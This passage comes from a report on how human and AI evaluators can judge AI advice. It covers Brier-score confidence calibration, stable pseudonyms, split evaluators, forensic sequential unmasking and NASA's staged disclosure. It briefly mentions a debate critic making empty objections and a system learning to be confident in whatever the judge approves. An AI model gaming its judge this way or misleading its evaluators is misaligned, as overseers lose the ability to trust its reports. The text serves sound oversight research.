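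### Confidence with a score attached

Hesitation can also be useful evidence. In one of the debate-training experiments described earlier, a critic agreed that a solution looked correct, then condemned it in the final turn. That reversal was the best sign that the objection was empty, but a list of the critic's final claims would omit it. A form could keep such signs by recording any claim that the author withdrew or contradicted.

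Words such as "probably" are harder to pass on, because AI judges are sensitive to tone. A number in a fixed field avoids that problem, but only if the system has a reason to report it honestly. A developer can give it one by scoring each stated probability against the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. If a system is right a share *q* of the time and always states the probability *p*, its average score is

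*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

A system that is right 70% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.21 if it reports 70% confidence in every answer and 0.25 if it reports 90%, so overstating its confidence makes its score worse. It can do better than 0.21 by reporting higher confidence in its stronger answers than in its weaker ones. If half its answers are right 95% of the time and the other half 45%, and it reports those confidence levels, it scores about 0.15.

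Evaluators can also use the scores to correct a system's stated confidence. If Model K's answers have been right only 70% of the time when it claimed 90% confidence, the official's form can show 70%.

The method needs outcomes, which are sometimes systematically missing. If the official keeps the well closed, nobody learns whether it would have been safe, so the records will mostly cover advice that officials followed. The score also gives no protection if the developer computes it from the judge's approval instead of the truth, because the system could then learn to be confident in whatever the judge accepts.

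Evaluators may also trust any number they see. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a suspect's face with three candidates, each shown with a similarity score attributed to a face-recognition system. The scores were random and none of the candidates was the suspect. Participants judged faces with higher scores to be more alike, and 74% wrongly identified one of the candidates. A number should at least come with the accuracy record of the system that produced it, and preferably be shown only after the evaluator has formed a view.

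An evaluator's confidence is also useful. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, discarding human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the same threshold raised human judges' accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising it to 85% added only one more percentage point and left about a quarter of the verdicts. Confidence was less informative for these judges, perhaps because they had no certified quotations.

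Groups can use confidence by giving more weight to members who are more sure. Human groups that voted this way after reading a debate were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a simple majority. Discussion can fail to use the same information. In panels of three identical AI judges, a lone dissenter was slightly more confident when right than when wrong, but seemed to give way to the other two at least as often.

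### Stable pseudonyms

A stable pseudonym is a code, such as "System 14", that appears on everything one system produces. It lets an evaluator learn how System 14 has performed, including whether it has misled her before, and see when three of five arguments come from it. She can do this without learning the system's name or developer.

Much of the code's value comes from the record attached to it, and a short record gives only an imprecise estimate of a system's accuracy. If the system was correct in 19 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 75% to almost 100%, compared with about 91% to 98% for 190 of 200. The record should also cover tasks similar to the one being evaluated, because a system that is good at finding leaks may be poor at judging contamination.

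Someone who knows the real identities has to assign the codes. Otherwise a developer could drop a code with a poor record and start again with a new one, or enter the same model under five codes and make one opinion look like five. A new version of a model needs a new code, or at least a visible note that the existing record belongs to an older version. Even when codes are assigned correctly, the systems may not be independent, because different models can share training data and errors. The organiser could therefore publish how often each pair of systems has been wrong together.

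Pseudonyms also bring back some of the bias that masking was meant to prevent. An evaluator who has seen System 14 do well may stop reading its arguments closely. An experiment mentioned earlier found that a good record can mislead people when a system later gets worse. An evaluator could also guess the system's real name from its style. Pseudonyms are therefore best when evaluators should use a source's record, and a poor choice when they should judge only the text.

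### Separate evaluators for content and source

Another option is to give the two kinds of evidence to different people or models. One evaluator judges the masked argument. Another, who never reads the argument, assesses the source's record, its interests, and the data and tools it had. A third person or a fixed formula combines the two reports.

NASA checks for conflicts of interest when it reviews masked research proposals, without showing reviewers the applicants' names. According to NASA's *Dual Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)*, a programme scientist compares the applicants' names and institutions with the reviewers' when assembling a panel. An AI developer could likewise have a program check that no judge shares a model family with a system it is judging, without telling the judge anything.

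The reports are hard to combine when their evidence overlaps. If the evaluators multiply their odds, they assume that the argument and the record tend to fail on different cases. But both may fail on the same cases, such as unusual problems that a system handles badly and that are also hard to judge.

Some evidence means little unless the evaluator knows its source. The French résumé experiment suggested that recruiters read the same mistake differently when they knew the applicant's background. Two evaluators who each see half the evidence cannot use the source to interpret the content. A partial fix is for the content evaluator to mark each claim she could not check. At Mill Lane, she might mark "the casing is now sealed" if she had no access to the repair log. The source evaluator could then find out whether Model K had ever seen the log, without reading the rest of the model's case.

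### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Staged disclosure lets one evaluator see the evidence but controls the order in which she sees it. Forensic scientists developed a version of it after well-known mistakes. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the error came partly from circular reasoning, in which the examiners let Mayfield's print guide what they saw in the unclear print from the case. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory moved to a more linear procedure partly because of this finding.

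The psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking to prevent this. For a fingerprint, it works as follows:

1. The examiner studies only the print from the crime scene and records its distinctive features.
2. She then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. If she wants to change her description of the first print, she documents the change, and the procedure limits which changes she may make.

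A fingerprint examiner needs the suspect's print, but it is the evidence most likely to bias her reading of the crime-scene print, so she sees it only after she has examined that print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* also recommends evidence line-ups, in which the examiner has to pick the right match from several similar prints.

An expanded version applies to other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant material. For example, a pathologist would examine a body before hearing anyone's account of the death, and a detective would watch the security video before reading witness statements.

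There is good evidence of the confirmation bias that this procedure addresses. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found it in 29 studies covering 14 forensic disciplines. This evidence does not establish how many errors the procedure prevents. The procedure is also difficult to apply outside the laboratory. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a recent review, finds it unclear how investigators could use the expanded version at a crime scene, and reports that there are no current guidelines on what they should be told before they arrive.

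### Team details after ranking at NASA

NASA uses staged disclosure to review research proposals, including requests to use its space telescopes. It piloted the method in 2020 and made it the default for its main research programmes in 2025. Applicants submit two documents. One describes the project without identifying the team, and the other lists the team's members, their expertise and the equipment they can use. NASA's *Guidelines for Proposers to ROSES Dual-Anonymous Peer Review Programs* forbid applicants to boast about their experience in the first document, even anonymously.

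The review has two stages. The panel evaluates and rates all the masked proposals. When those ratings are final, it receives the team documents, but only for proposals with a realistic chance of selection. It then puts each of those teams in one of three categories:

- **Uniquely qualified.** The team is exceptionally capable and has singular access to expertise or resources on which the project critically depends.
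- **Qualified.** The team has the expertise, time and equipment to do the work. NASA expects the overwhelming majority of teams to fall here.
- **Not qualified.** The team has severe gaps in its expertise or resources.

The panel must justify in writing any rating in the top or bottom category, and it cannot later change its rating of the proposal. During the discussion, a NASA employee called a leveler stops the reviewers from speculating about who the applicants are.

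NASA does not expect perfect anonymity, and says the benefit comes from a style of writing that separates the work from the people. Its default check on the team is light because it treats the ability to write an excellent proposal as strong evidence that the team can do the work. That reasoning fails for some projects, such as building flight hardware, where success also depends on specialised facilities and institutional support. Programmes for such projects can review the team more thoroughly, and the official who selects proposals then considers the reports on both the proposal and the team.

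AI outputs also differ in how much evaluators need to know about the source. A correct proof is enough to show that the system could produce one, so evaluators need little information about the system. The value of a plan for managing a town's water over the next year depends on whether the system can carry it out, which the plan alone doesn't show.

In three programmes that NASA compared, the success rate of proposals from smaller universities and colleges more than doubled after the change, while rates for large research universities barely changed. The comparison covers about 4,500 proposals before the change and 1,000 after it, and other things may have changed between the two periods. NASA also surveyed reviewers who had used the method, and 80% agreed that it improved the quality of the review, while 84% wanted to keep it. The survey measured opinions about the process, not whether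 NASA now funds better research.

### Staged disclosure for AI outputs

The same method could work on Model K's advice. The official reads the masked claims, gives a verdict with a probability, and lists the claims she had to take on trust. She then sees Model K's record, its link to the utility, and whether any other advice came from the same system. If she changes her verdict, she records the new one and her reason.

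Unlike NASA's panels, the evaluator can revise her conclusion after seeing the source, but the original stays on file, so a developer can measure whether the source information helps. Suppose evaluators judge 100 cases with known answers and change their verdicts in 12 of them after seeing the source, nine times from wrong to right and three times from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by six percentage points. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the developer would need more cases before concluding that disclosure helps.

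A person who has written down a verdict may defend it. If persuasive text misled the official at the first stage, learning of the source's poor record at the second may not change her verdict enough. With AI judges, a developer can avoid this problem by running one copy on the masked text and a fresh copy, which has not given an earlier verdict, on the text with its source.

Committing to an answer first can also help evaluators judge the output, as it did for the mathematics judge that had to write its own answer before grading one. However, a weak overseer may not have a useful answer to commit to.

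Staged disclosure can still lose evidence if only the best-rated outputs reach the second stage. A team whose strengths do not show in an anonymous proposal never gets to present them, like the French applicants whose anonymous résumés did not get them an interview. An evaluator can reduce this loss by also revealing the source for a random sample of rejected outputs and checking how many verdicts change.

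The developer also has to decide which verdict to use in training. The masked verdict is a better basis for rewarding a single answer, because if the reward is based on the revised verdict, a system with a good record will earn approval for weaker answers. The revised verdict suits the official's decision about whether to act on the advice and reopen the well.
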